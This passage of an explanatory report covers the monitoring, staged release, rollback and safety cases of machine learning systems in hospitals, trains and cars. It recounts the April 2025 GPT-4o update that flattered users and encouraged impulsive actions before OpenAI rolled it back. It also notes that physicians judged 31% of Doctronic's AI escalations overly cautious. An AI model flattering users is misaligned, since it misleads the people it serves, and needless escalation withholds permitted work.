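The sepsis model in the hypothetical department from the start of the report can illustrate the result. It flagged about 200 of every 1,000 patients. Of those flagged, 40 had sepsis, and the model missed another 10 patients who did. If it now flags 230 of every 1,000, there are at least three possible explanations for the increase.

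| Explanation | Patients with sepsis | Missed by the model | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| More patients look ill, but flagged and unflagged patients carry the same risks as before | 56 | 10 | 20% |
| Sepsis is more common, but patients with and without it look the same as before | 95 | 19 | 33% |
| Sepsis is no more common, but the model flags more patients without it | 50 | 10 | 17% |

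The first explanation assumes covariate shift and the second assumes label shift. Each assumption leads to a definite estimate, but someone has to look at patients' records to find out which one is true, because the number of flags is not enough to tell.

An accuracy estimate made without outcomes still helps a hospital decide when to check the model more closely. If the estimate drops suddenly, the hospital can ask clinicians to review a random sample of recent cases. If the true accuracy is 90%, a review of 200 cases would usually measure it to within about 4 percentage points.

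### When the model changes the outcome

As the Duke team warned, outcomes can also mislead if staff act on the predictions, because successful treatment makes a correct alert look false. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors may then prevent the low blood pressure with fluids and hydrocortisone.

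Suppose 50 patients would develop low blood pressure without extra treatment. The model flags 40 of them, along with 60 patients who would not develop it, and treatment prevents 20 of the 40 cases.

| | Without treatment | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop low blood pressure | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| All patients who develop low blood pressure | 50 | 30 |
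| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The CUSUM chart described above would eventually raise an alarm about this model, even though its predictions are still as accurate as before. If the treatment always worked, the recorded sensitivity would be zero. If the hospital then retrained the model on these records, the new version could learn that such patients are at low risk and stop warning about them.

Feedback can also make a harmful model look accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that denies an artificial lung to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. The model gives transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival, so the hospital denies them the treatment and they die, as predicted. After retraining, the model puts their chance at 0%. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* concludes more generally that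 a model can stay accurate after release while harming patients, and that a worse ranking of patients may be a sign of benefit.

Feedback also makes Kopanitsa's results harder to interpret. The two systems whose calibration worsened most, one for sepsis and one for general deterioration, increasingly overestimated risk. They were also the two that flagged patients to ward or emergency staff for urgent attention. Late and missing inputs may have caused the overestimates, but successful treatment would have the same effect.

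An easy first step is to record what staff do after each alert, as the San Diego sepsis system does. If the share of false alarms rises while nurses respond more often and fewer patients die, a likely explanation is that treatment is preventing the outcomes the model predicts. A hospital needs a stronger method to find out how accurate the model would be without treatment.

**Withholding some alerts.** The software hides the alert for a small random share of patients, who receive ordinary care, and the hospital compares their outcomes with the predictions. This keeps the alerts from affecting the outcomes being measured, but it is slow and can lead to deaths. If the hospital withholds alerts from 5% of patients and the prevalence of sepsis is 7%, it needs about 31,200 patients to get 109 septic patients whose alerts were withheld. In San Diego, the alert prevented an estimated 1.9 deaths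 per 100 septic patients. If that estimate is right, withholding alerts from 109 septic patients to measure sensitivity once would lead to about two extra deaths.

Withholding alerts is easier to defend when nobody yet knows whether they help, or when the stakes are low. A hospital could also withhold them only from patients just above the alert threshold, who have the least to gain. It would then learn how accurate the model is near the threshold, but not among the patients at highest risk.

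**Randomising treatment or whole wards.** Feng and colleagues (2023) consider a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors use the prediction to decide whether to book a follow-up appointment, and the hospital could instead make that decision at random. Many ethics committees might accept this for appointments, but few would accept it for antibiotics in suspected sepsis. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest giving the model to randomly chosen wards or hospitals and comparing patients' outcomes, which measures both the model's accuracy and whether it helps. Such trials are expensive and can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date. Introducing the model to wards in random order means they all get it eventually, but patients in the last wards still wait.

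With causal adjustment, the hospital leaves care unchanged and corrects for the effect of treatment statistically. One approach uses only untreated patients and gives more weight to those who resemble treated ones. If doctors treat 90% of high-scoring patients, each untreated high-scoring patient counts as ten. The estimate becomes unstable when doctors treat almost all high-scoring patients, as they should if the alert works.

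Feng and colleagues (2022) avoid the weights by comparing untreated patients with the same risk score over time. This is valid if, among patients with the same score, doctors' choices do not depend on anything else that predicts the outcome. It can also be valid if they do, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose that among patients with a score of 30%, doctors treat the sickest, so only 20% of the untreated ones have the outcome. If that figure later rises to 28% and doctors still choose whom to treat in the same way, the risk at that score has risen by 8 percentage points.

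The method puts no patient at extra risk, but the hospital cannot fully check the assumption behind it. Doctors may come to trust the model more and start treating patients they would once have left untreated. The untreated group then becomes healthier, which can hide a real rise in risk.

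## How should a model be released, changed and withdrawn?

After careful testing, an organisation still has a lot to learn about a model at release. **Staged release** limits the harm from problems that testing missed by giving the model more patients or more independence in steps, each depending on the results of the last.

### The Utah acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health diagnoses acne and prescribes creams and gels. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physician review has three stages. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), the details below come from Nolla Health's announcement.

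| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | All later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation and side effect | None stated |

To advance, the AI needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Fixed rules exclude children, pregnant patients and people with severe acne, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If a severe adverse event occurs, the whole service returns to physician approval, and the company must report the event within 24 hours.

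Stage 1 tests whether physicians accept the AI's prescriptions and puts patients at little risk. But if physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. The physicians also see the AI's choice before they judge it, so automation bias may raise the figure. Acne treatments often take two or three months to work, so a four-week stage mainly measures physicians' opinions.

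Stage 2 gives the first evidence of what happens when the AI acts alone. A wrong prescription can now go unnoticed for a week, which is tolerable for an acne cream but would not be for a heart drug. Even if 500 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could be as high as 0.6% by the 3/n rule. If the true rate were one in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of no such events among the 500 patients.

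Stage 3 can reveal a decline in quality, but a 10% sample is slow to catch uncommon errors. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a month and 1% of them contain a particular mistake. The monthly sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including one, so the mistake would take about five months to turn up. Patients will report a rash sooner, but may not report that a cream had no effect.

Utah has already had to adjust an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. The first gate was 250 prescriptions in total across 191 drugs, so a group of drugs could have moved to lighter review after very few cases from that group. The state now requires 250 in each group. A third pilot, for psychiatric medicines, has stricter gates than the acne pilot. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* gives them as more than 98% agreement over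 250 cases and 99% over the next 1,000.

Doctronic's early results also show why a gate needs more than one measure. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew but considered 31% of its clinical escalations overly cautious. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The company said it could tune the system to approve more renewals. If it does, the 91% figure will apply only to the earlier version, and the newly approved cases will be those with the least supporting evidence.

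### Who can stop a model?

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after the state signed the agreement. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day, in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that a physician still reviewed every refill, and the pilot continued. The board could only recommend a suspension, while the state's AI office can end an agreement at any time. The board and the office have since formed a joint working group.

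Hospitals need to settle this kind of question before an alarm goes off. Health Data Management's report of ECRI's November 2026 advice distinguishes three decisions that each need an owner: overriding one output, suspending the model across a unit, and bringing it back. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026), written for US health organisations that buy AI, gives a fuller sequence of tasks. The last column of the table below shows one reasonable way for a hospital to assign them.

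| Step | What it involves | Who needs the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Rule out chance or a faulty monitor, and judge the severity | The analyst on duty, with a clinician |
| Limit use | Override outputs, or restrict the model to some wards | Any clinician for one output, the unit's manager for a ward |
| Roll back or switch off | Return to an earlier version or to ordinary care | A named senior clinician, reachable at night |
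| Find the cause | Compare versions, inputs and settings | The technical lead, with a contractual right to the supplier's help |
| Repair | Mend the data feed, the software or the model | The hospital or the supplier, depending on the fault |
| Re-validate | Test the repaired system on recent local cases | Someone who did not make the repair |
| Restore | Return to use, with closer monitoring at first | The senior clinician who answers for the risk |

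A hospital should limit the use of a faulty model before it knows the cause, because finding and fixing a fault often takes days. But switching a model off can also cause harm. If a sepsis alert saves lives, some patients may die because it is off. The Council therefore recommends suspending a model when the risk of harm outweighs the benefit of continuing to use it. Night staff will find this hard to judge unless someone has written down in advance how much harm is too much.

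Rolling back helps only if an update caused the problem. If the patients have changed, the old version will probably fail as well. Even after a bad update, the Council recommends a short re-validation of the old version, because laboratory codes or equipment may have changed since the hospital last used it. It also advises hospitals to rehearse these steps with their suppliers and to set a contractual deadline for reporting faults, for example 2 to 24 hours depending on severity.

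An investigator will need records of:

- the model's version, training data, settings and thresholds, with the dates they took effect;
- the exact inputs the model received, and when each one arrived;
- the output, what the user saw, and what the user did next;
- alarms, and who responded to them;
- every decision to suspend, roll back or restore, with the reason.

The log has to keep the exact images the model received. The Toronto kidney model failed because its new images were PNG files. If the hospital had converted them to JPEG to save space in the log, an investigator who reran the model on the logged images would have found almost nothing wrong. The hospital also has to keep the records until after the outcomes are known.

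### Recalibrating, retraining or replacing

The repair should match the cause. If a broken laboratory feed makes a model's predictions worse, the hospital should fix the feed. Retraining the model on the faulty records would fit it to the fault, and its predictions would get worse again once the feed was fixed.

| Change | What it alters | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrating | How scores become probabilities | The ranking is good but the probabilities are wrong | Too few local cases |
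| Retraining | The learned rule, using newer cases | Inputs now relate differently to outcomes | New errors, and misleading outcomes |
| Replacing | The design, the inputs or the supplier | The old design no longer suits the task | Most earlier evidence no longer applies |

Retraining on both file types restored the Toronto model's performance. Recalibration could not have done this, because the model's ranking was no better than chance on the new images. Retraining also kept the model for nausea after surgery well calibrated through the pandemic, but retraining the Hong Kong models on nine years of newer records barely improved their ranking. Retraining seems to help most when something specific has changed and the new data contain enough examples of it.

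Sharon Davis and colleagues proposed a way to choose how much to update a model in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (2019). Their procedure tests several options on recent cases, from no change to full retraining, and recommends the simplest one that does about as well as the best. This makes sense for small hospitals in particular, because a simple correction has fewer numbers to estimate and so needs fewer cases.

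Retraining can do harm when the model has changed the outcomes it learns from. In the earlier example, treatment cut the number of low blood pressure cases among 100 flagged patients from 40 to 20. Suppose doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%.

1. The first version correctly gives these patients a 40% risk. Doctors treat them, and 20 develop the condition.
2. The hospital retrains the model on those records. The second version gives similar patients a 20% risk, so doctors do not treat them, and 40 develop the condition.
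3. The third version learns from the untreated patients, returns to 40%, and treatment resumes.

Every second version leads to 20 avoidable cases per 100 patients, although each version fits its own training records perfectly. Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this kind of feedback in 2023 with intensive care records, and a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. To avoid this, a hospital has to record who received treatment and estimate each patient's risk without it, using the methods for feedback described in the previous section.

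### Old and new versions side by side

Running the old and new versions on the same live cases is the most direct way to find out whether the new one fails where the old one did well.

*Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) proposes a process built around this for a model that detects obstacles ahead of a driverless train. Engineers test the new model alone, then in a simulation with the train's other software, then on the real hardware. On the track, it first runs in **shadow mode**, the railway version of a silent trial. If that goes well, it operates the train in further field tests, and an independent assessor reviews the safety case before the train enters service. Railways have traditionally updated software only every few months or years because reassessment is slow, so the researchers want to automate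 as much of the process as possible.

Comparing versions on the same cases also takes less data. Suppose two versions of a yes-or-no model score 10,000 cases and disagree on 300. The new version is right in 180 of these and the old one in 120, so the new version makes 60 fewer errors. That difference is about 3.5 times what chance would typically produce. If each version had scored a separate set of 10,000 cases, with error rates around 5%, the same difference would be only about twice the typical chance variation. Staff also need to check only the 300 disagreements to learn which version is better. They should check the 120 new errors most closely, because these could all come from one ward or one group of patients.

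In shadow mode, the old version stays in control, so the test doesn't show the results of the new version's decisions. If the old version brakes early, for example, the test can't show what would have happened if the new one had braked late. The new version therefore eventually needs a limited rollout, in which it takes control at a few sites.

Changing a whole fleet at once is risky because a fault appears everywhere before anyone can respond. For example, an update to 1,000 scanners that each make 50 scans a day might cause one serious failure in every 10,000 scans. Engineers might recognise the pattern after three failures and need two days to withdraw the update.

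| Scanners updated first | Days until the third failure | Failures before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 13 |
| 100 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 60 | 3 |

Starting with 100 scanners avoids most of the harm, while starting with ten avoids little more and takes ten times as long to reveal the fault. A maker that tried the update on ten scanners for two weeks would have an even chance of seeing no failures, and might then release it to everyone. The first sites should also differ from one another, because a fault that depends on one type of scanner or patient will not appear at sites without that type.

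A fleet-wide fault can also overwhelm the fallback. One hospital can borrow staff or send patients elsewhere while its system is down, but this does not work if every nearby hospital has the same fault at the same time.

### An update withdrawn within days

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because of problems it found through monitoring after release. The update had made the underlying model, GPT-4o, so flattering and agreeable that it validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published the timeline in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

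| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update |
| 25–27 April | Staff monitor early use and user feedback, and conclude that the behaviour is unacceptable |
| Late on 27 April | OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI responded in a sound order, with a quick partial fix and then a full rollback, but its checks before release were weaker. The new version had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released it anyway. The flattery came partly from a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. The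 trial could not expose the problem because it relied on much the same measure, users' approval.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Getting permission each time is slow for a model that needs regular retraining. Under a 2022 law, the agency can approve a **predetermined change control plan** together with the device, and the maker can carry out the changes in the plan without a new application for each. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

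A plan has three parts:

1. A description of each intended change.
2. A protocol for making and testing it, which covers the data, the retraining method, the tests, the results the new version must achieve, and how the maker will release the update and inform users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, including how several changes might combine.

For example, the maker of a model that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays might plan to retrain it each year and to add two new brands of X-ray machine. The protocol could require testing on at least 300 new images from each brand, kept out of the training data, and a sensitivity no lower than the current version's. If the new version misses the target, the maker cannot release it under the plan. Setting the target before seeing the results is the main safeguard, because it prevents the maker from lowering the target to fit a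 disappointing model.

The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain that the plan covers only the changes it describes, made exactly as described. Using the same model to find lung cancer would be a new purpose and need a new application. A significant change to the plan itself would generally need one too.

Few makers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who call the low uptake a "missed opportunity" to improve devices. Of the roughly 1,000 AI devices the FDA had authorised by the end of 2024, between 15 and about 33 had a plan (1.5% to 3%), depending on the count. Makers may find it hard to predict what changes they will want, or may sell models they do not intend to retrain. No published study seems to compare how devices perform with and without a plan, so the case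 for plans still relies more on reasoning than on measured results.

An update can meet its targets on the maker's test data and still disrupt a particular hospital. The hospital may need a new alert threshold, as hospitals did with the second Epic sepsis model. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises hospitals to try each supplier update in a test environment before using it live, and to check afterwards that it has not reset their security settings. The American Hospital Association (2026) describes one health system that reviews its AI tools every year and after each major upgrade, and requires a named owner to report the results to its AI committee.

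## How is a safety case built for a machine learning component?

An organisation that tests, monitors and updates a model collects a large number of results, and someone still has to judge whether they add up to a safe system. A safety case sets out that judgement so that other people can check it. It has four kinds of part:

- A **claim** is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the model misses at most 5% of cases".
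- The **context** is the setting in which the claim is supposed to hold.
- The **evidence** consists of test results, records, proofs and reviews.
- The **argument** explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model like the one in Toronto to identify babies whose swollen kidneys need surgery. A very short case might read:

- Claim: the model misses at most 5% of the kidneys that need surgery.
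- Context: babies under two at this hospital, two named ultrasound machines, images saved as JPEG files, and a radiologist who still reads every scan.
- Argument: the model met the target on recent patients of the same kind, and the software blocks images unlike those in the test.
- Evidence: a silent trial in which the model caught all 60 kidneys that needed surgery, and a test in which the software refused every PNG file.

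Sixty successes only just support the 5% claim under the 3/n rule. If the 60 images came from 40 babies, they were not independent trials, so the evidence is too weak. If the hospital buys a third ultrasound machine, the context no longer holds, and the hospital must argue the claim again even though no test result has changed.

Engineers often draw larger cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which each claim branches into smaller claims until evidence supports every branch.

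### From a pattern to a method

Researchers at the University of York developed the best-known method for building a machine learning safety case. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) presents their reusable argument, whose main claim is that a model meets its safety requirements in its operating context. They chose this claim over one about accuracy because an accurate model can still make errors that hurt people.

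The pattern also requires a separate argument for trusting each thing the main claim relies on, including the requirements, the data and the test results. For example, engineers who cite training scans might have to show that the scans cover all four models of MRI machine that UK hospitals use. Picardi and colleagues prefer a separate assurance team that collects its own difficult test cases and hides them from the developers until the model is final.

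They treated the argument about the model as one part of a larger case, alongside arguments about integration, monitoring and updates, but left most of the deployment work for later. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), largely by the same researchers, develops the deployment stage in detail and expands the earlier process into a full method.

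| Stage | What engineers must produce, besides a written argument |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that the component must meet, taken from the hazards of the whole system |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable limits on the model's performance and robustness, and a check that they preserve the original intent |
| 3. Data | Data requirements with reasons, three separate datasets, a log of how the team made them, and validation results |
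| 4. Learning | The model, the developers' own test results, and a log of design decisions |
| 5. Verification | Results on data the developers never saw, or mathematical proofs, and a log of how the team kept the work independent |
| 6. Deployment | Results of tests in the full system, and a log of the errors to expect |

Engineers may repeat the stages several times, since they can have to return to the data or even the requirements after a failed test. AMLAS covers only the component, and mainly models that learn once from labelled examples. The engineers and regulators responsible for the whole system decide how much risk is acceptable.

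### What AMLAS requires at deployment

Engineers repeat the deployment stage for every update. They first write down the assumptions they made when building and testing the model, then add a check for each important one. For example, if a pedestrian detector works only in daylight, the car can measure the light and return control to the driver when it gets too dark. The safety case must then also show that the driver has time to take over.

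Next, engineers predict how the model will go wrong and record this in an erroneous behaviour log. The rest of the system has to stay safe despite these errors. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a detector that is right on 80% of images. If the car follows the majority of five successive images, and errors are independent, it is right with probability

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 94%

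Errors on successive images are often not independent, so the log needs to record which errors tend to persist, because a majority vote across images cannot correct them.

Integration tests then check the whole system in defined scenarios, such as changing lanes or crossing a roundabout. They can reveal faults that tests of the model alone would miss, such as a car's computer being too slow to run the model. Engineers may use a simulator if they can show that it represents real conditions well enough. Tyre friction and sensor noise are hard to simulate, so Hawkins and colleagues prefer tests on the real system where practical. In one of their examples, a hospital tries out an eye disease model for six months while clinicians continue to make every diagnosis.

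Finally, engineers must argue that the component will stay safe throughout its use. Part of the evidence for this claim can only come from operation, after release. AMLAS requires monitoring for the predicted errors and an acceptable response to each, but refers engineers to other guidance for evidence from operation.

### SMIRK: from a hazard to numbers

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so the best example to study comes from a research project. A group of Swedish companies and researchers built SMIRK, an emergency braking system, for a commercial driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) publishes the system's complete AMLAS safety case, along with the software and 185 GB of images.

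When SMIRK's radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a model checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a runtime monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The car brakes only if the monitor accepts the image and the detection passes a few simple rules, such as one that rejects pedestrians detected in mid-air.

The team derived its requirements in five steps:

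1. It identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something else, which the team called ghost braking. This can be fatal too, and the driver has almost no chance of preventing it.
2. It set one requirement for the whole system, which was to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
3. It gave the machine learning component two requirements: to recognise pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, and to reject inputs unlike the training data.
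4. It turned these into numerical limits, and added that the component must recognise upright people whatever their pose, size or appearance.
5. It wrote 20 requirements for the data. For example, the images had to show pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres and at speeds from standing still to 15 km/h.

The team took the 93% detection limit from an example in AMLAS and adapted other limits from earlier research. It checked that 93% worked for SMIRK but did not derive the figure from an acceptable number of deaths or injuries. This is a weak point in the safety case, because a model can meet a limit that is too lenient.

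The simulator had eight human figures. The developers trained the model on two men and a woman. Engineers from another company tested it on a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker, none of whom were in the training data.

| Requirement | Limit | Model alone | Model with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
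| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The component also located pedestrians to within 13 cm, against a limit of 50 cm, and took at most 52 milliseconds per image, against a limit of 100.

### Did SMIRK meet its requirements?

Borg and colleagues concluded that the component met every requirement, but their own figures leave two doubts.

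The model alone exceeded the limit on false detections, so the safety case depends on the monitor. But the monitor also rejected real people, which raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. As a result, the component failed the requirement in the table's last row. As written, that requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences. The component's result was 2.3%, but the team compared it with a limit of 3% and recorded a pass. The paper does not explain why the two limits differ.

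The other doubt concerns the road worker, who accounts for 92% of the extra misses. The published counts imply that the component missed him in about 9% of images within 50 metres, although the limit for all pedestrians is 7%. The team checked the limits separately for children, whom it considered the hardest group, but not for the worker. A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs may well reject a person in unfamiliar clothes, and road workers spend more time near traffic than most people. SMIRK also ignores an object permanently once the monitor has rejected it, so a rejection in a single image can prevent it from braking for a person.

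Accepting more undetected pedestrians to reduce unnecessary braking can be reasonable if an attentive driver is ready to brake. In the Tempe crash, the driver was distracted and the car killed a pedestrian.

The team also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a simple shape such as a cone. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes, and the results were the same when the team varied the scenarios slightly at random. Only four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios included the road worker, which is too few to settle the doubt about him.

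In two of the 25 scenarios, the car still hit the pedestrian. In one, it slowed from 11 metres per second to about 3. In the other, the pedestrian was running towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full 16 metres per second. The paper does not explain why the car lost so little speed in what should have been about a second of braking. Neither collision broke the system requirement, which sets when SMIRK must brake but does not require it to prevent a crash.

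### What the simulator leaves unproved

The simulated world contained a rural road in clear daylight, a car travelling at up to 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, with no other traffic. It included only what the team had put there, so SMIRK never had to distinguish a person from a dog, a road sign or a shadow. Its low rate of false detections is therefore weak evidence about ghost braking on a real road. All the pedestrians had the same radar signature, which Borg and colleagues acknowledge could have affected the results. In earlier work, Borg and other researchers ran very similar tests in two simulators and got considerably different results.

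The case also assumes clear daylight throughout, but has a gap in monitoring that assumption. An early version of the monitor examined the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall and fog, but it could not tell simple shapes from people. The final version examines only the area around the detected object, and the paper describes no other check for darkness or fog, though a real car would need one.

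SMIRK shows that a small team can complete an AMLAS safety case and that outsiders can learn a lot from it. The case does not establish that the system would be safe on a road, and SMIRK's developers warn users never to put it in a real vehicle.

### safe.trAIn: keeping a case current

SMIRK's safety case describes one version of one model. The German project safe.trAIn, which ended in March 2025, worked on a safety case for a driverless regional train whose obstacle detector would keep changing. Zeller and colleagues proposed a process for it in which the safety case is a computer model linked to the train's design and test results, and each round of training and testing adds new evidence for the independent assessor.

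The 2023 work left the hardest parts unresolved. Software can replace an old test score with a new one, but a person has to decide whether the safety argument still holds when the train moves to a different kind of line. Assessors also need to know which earlier results they can reuse. If an update changes only the obstacle detector, the brake tests may still be valid, but the tests of how the two work together may not be.

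The project also worked on individual components. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes a method for building the safety case for one that marks which pixels of a camera image show the track. Engineers list the known weaknesses of this kind of model, turn each into testable requirements, and collect evidence that the component meets them. If an updated component fails a test, they can trace which part of the safety case the failure affects.

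According to *safe train*, an account by the German standards body DIN, the partners developed the driverless system as a concept and validated it in a virtual test field. VDE, a German engineering association, lists a safety architecture and a concept for the safety case among the results, and started work on two technical specifications. This work is a useful start, but nobody has yet had to keep this safety case current through years of passenger service.

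Later projects have chosen easier settings. AutomatedTrain, a separate German project, moves empty trains at no more than 40 km/h, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German railways' digitalisation programme. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* reports that one of the project's trains has prepared itself and travelled without a driver on an open network. RemODtrAIn, which builds on both projects, is developing remote control for trains in depots, supported by AI obstacle detection, according to Railways Africa's *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations* (2025). Low speeds and empty trains reduce the harm an error can do, so developers have less to prove in the safety case.

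Other industries are pursuing the same idea. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, calls it continuous recertification, in which monitoring during operation triggers the collection of new evidence and a new safety evaluation when conditions change.

### Safety cases that confirm what their authors want

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown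 for decades, and had missed the danger that probably caused the fire.

Independent review, the usual safeguard, can miss problems. An independent adviser approved the Nimrod safety case without properly checking the work. SMIRK had an independent test team, but the mismatch between the 1% and 3% limits still appeared in the paper. Reviewers need enough time, access to the raw results and the authority to reject a case, and even then they may share the assumptions of the people who wrote it.

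A more demanding approach is for the team to write down why each claim might be false and answer each reason with evidence. Engineers call these reasons **defeaters**. For SMIRK, one defeater would be that the monitor may reject people whose clothes differ from those in the training data. To answer it, the team would have had to compare the human figures one by one, which would have exposed the problem with the road worker. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) mentions that researchers have begun to use language models to suggest defeaters. This may produce a longer list, but nobody can know that it is complete.

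### From the model to the system

Evidence about a model may not support a claim about the system. SMIRK's testers counted a detection as false if the box the model drew around a person overlapped too little with the correct box, even though braking would have been right. A model can also do well on individual images while the car fails to stop. AMLAS reduces this problem by starting from system hazards and ending with integration tests, but engineers still have to make the argument that connects them.

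Sometimes no evidence about a single model could be enough to support a safety case. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) studied driverless freight trains and concluded from the available performance data that one machine learning channel could not meet the required safety level of less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. They proposed using two channels and having the train assume there is an obstacle if either channel reports one. Their argument depends on the channels failing independently, so they also require a statistical test of that assumption.

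### How confident should a reader be?

It is tempting to give each claim a probability and combine them. Suppose a safety case needs ten claims to be true and its authors are 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ = 60%

If a safety case depends on ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true depends mostly on how the claims are related, which nobody has measured. It could be as high as 95% if the claims all depend on the same assumption, because they may then be true or false together. It falls to 50% if only one claim can be false at a time. The 95% for each claim is also usually an opinion.

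In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed published methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They showed that the methods could give implausible results, and advised against relying on them without further validation. People writing a safety case can instead state which claims they are least sure of and what evidence would change their minds.

Measurements from operation can also test a claim directly. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, recommends safety performance indicators, which each link a measurement to a claim in the safety case and set a limit for it. For a real car with a system like SMIRK, an indicator could be how often the camera model misses a person whom another sensor later confirms. If the rate exceeds the limit, the claim is false, and engineers can act before anyone is hurt. The indicator cannot count a person whom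 every sensor missed, a weakness it shares with all monitoring that lacks full ground truth.

### Few public cases

Most safety cases stay private, so outsiders cannot check them or learn from their mistakes. Borg and colleagues believed theirs was the first fully open case for a machine learning component in a driver assistance system. Their industrial partners worried so much about liability that the team removed most of the information about who had contributed what. Aurora, a US self-driving company, published the structure of its safety case in 2021, which shows what the company intends to prove but not whether it has done so.

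Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some details, such as information that would help an attacker, but they could still publish the claims, limits, test counts and unresolved doubts. Readers can see SMIRK's problem with the road worker only because the team published its counts for each group of pedestrians.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases work. Britain began to require them for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Serious leaks of oil and gas later became rarer, but the same reforms changed inspection, equipment and the regulator itself, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the safety cases. Leveson noted in 2011 that most papers about safety cases explained how to write them or gave opinions about them, without data on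 whether they work. No later study seems to have compared accident rates between similar companies with and without safety cases.

For machine learning components, the evidence is weaker still, because few systems have been in service with a published safety case for long enough to count accidents. The argument for writing a safety case is that it makes people state limits and assumptions in a form that others can test. The errors in SMIRK's case show that this is a benefit, but it protects the public only if someone checks the case and has the power to delay the release.

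## What do regulators require after release?

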